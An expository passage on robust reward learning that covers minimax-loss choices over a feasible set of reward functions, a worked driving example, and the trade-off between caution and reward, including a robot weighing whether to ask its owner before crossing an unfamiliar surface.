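Once an unforeseen task has arrived, the system can work out how much it might lose by relying on what it already has. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the feasible set $\mathcal R$. If $L(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward function is $r$, the system chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, and that loss is

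$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal R} L(r,x)$$

In the house with uneven floors, the robot with the tray could lose at most 11 by walking slowly and at most 19 by walking fast. It should therefore walk slowly if it has to act at once, but a possible loss of 11 is a good reason to ask first.

Skalse and colleagues' earlier test asked only whether every reward function in the feasible set leads to the same choice. That can be too strict. Suppose one function values option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 0, while another values them at 0.9 and 1. They favour different options, so the answers fail the test, but always choosing option 1 can lose at most 0.1. Choosing option 1 with a probability of about 0.91 lowers the largest expected loss to 0.09. (The equal mixture that Lazzati and Metelli suggest for this case could lose 0.5.)

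An example of the method uses a road that has three lanes and contains balls, squares and triangles. Alice values reaching a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, but the system isn't given these values. It has to estimate how much more she would like a driver who always steers right than one who always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. The system has six pieces of feedback: one set of demonstrations, two comparisons of driving policies and three comparisons of trajectories.

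Among the reward functions that fit all six, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be off by at most 0.82. Its actual error is 0.19. A system that picked an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set might answer 1.02 when the truth was −0.62, an error of 1.64.

The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback aren't enough to determine which driver Alice prefers. If the system had to choose for her now, steering right could lose up to 0.62 and steering left up to 1.02. Steering right is the safer choice, and it happens to be correct, but the system would have good reason to ask Alice another question. It could calculate the range and these possible losses without knowing her true values, which makes the measure useful when a new task arrives.

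The same approach works before any task is known. The system can estimate the reward function itself by choosing the one whose greatest distance from any function in the feasible set is smallest. This function may not fit the answers. The designer must also choose a measure of distance, and that choice favours some future tasks over others, just as counting bits does.

A small worst-case loss is reassuring only if the feasible set contains the true reward function. If the model lacks a feature that matters, such as wet ground, the calculated loss can be zero for a route the owner would hate. The system needs a separate check for inputs unlike any it asked about, such as a surface its sensors haven't recorded.

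### The price of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that theirs would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava. In Liampas's simulations, the cautious planner's rewards were much more predictable than an ordinary planner's, but also much lower while the system was unsure of the true reward function. The cautious planner tended to stay near its starting point and ignore the goal. The gap closed only when the system had almost identified the true reward function, and by then caution was no longer necessary.

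Suppose a delivery robot can save four minutes by crossing a type of surface it has never encountered. There is a 2% chance that crossing would do damage as bad as 100 minutes of delay. The robot's owner would know whether it would cause that damage, but asking takes a minute of the owner's time.

| Policy | Expected gain, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Take the detour, as the worst case requires | 0 |
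| Cross without asking | 4 − 0.02 × 100 = 2 |
| Ask, then cross if it is safe | 0.98 × 4 − 1 = 2.92 |

If the robot can't reach the owner, the choice depends on how reliable the 2% estimate is. Crossing has the higher expected value until the chance of damage reaches 4%. But an estimate that precise would be hard to defend for a surface nobody anticipated, and the detour adds only four minutes.

Marklund and colleagues describe a less extreme form of caution, which limits how far an agent may move away from a harmless default while pursuing its stated reward. They prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with the right limit can improve on the default even if its reward function contains very little information. Without a limit, the same reward function could lead to catastrophe. The limit also caps how much good the agent can do. They suggest that updating the reward function during use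 might avoid this loss, but leave open when such updates would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.
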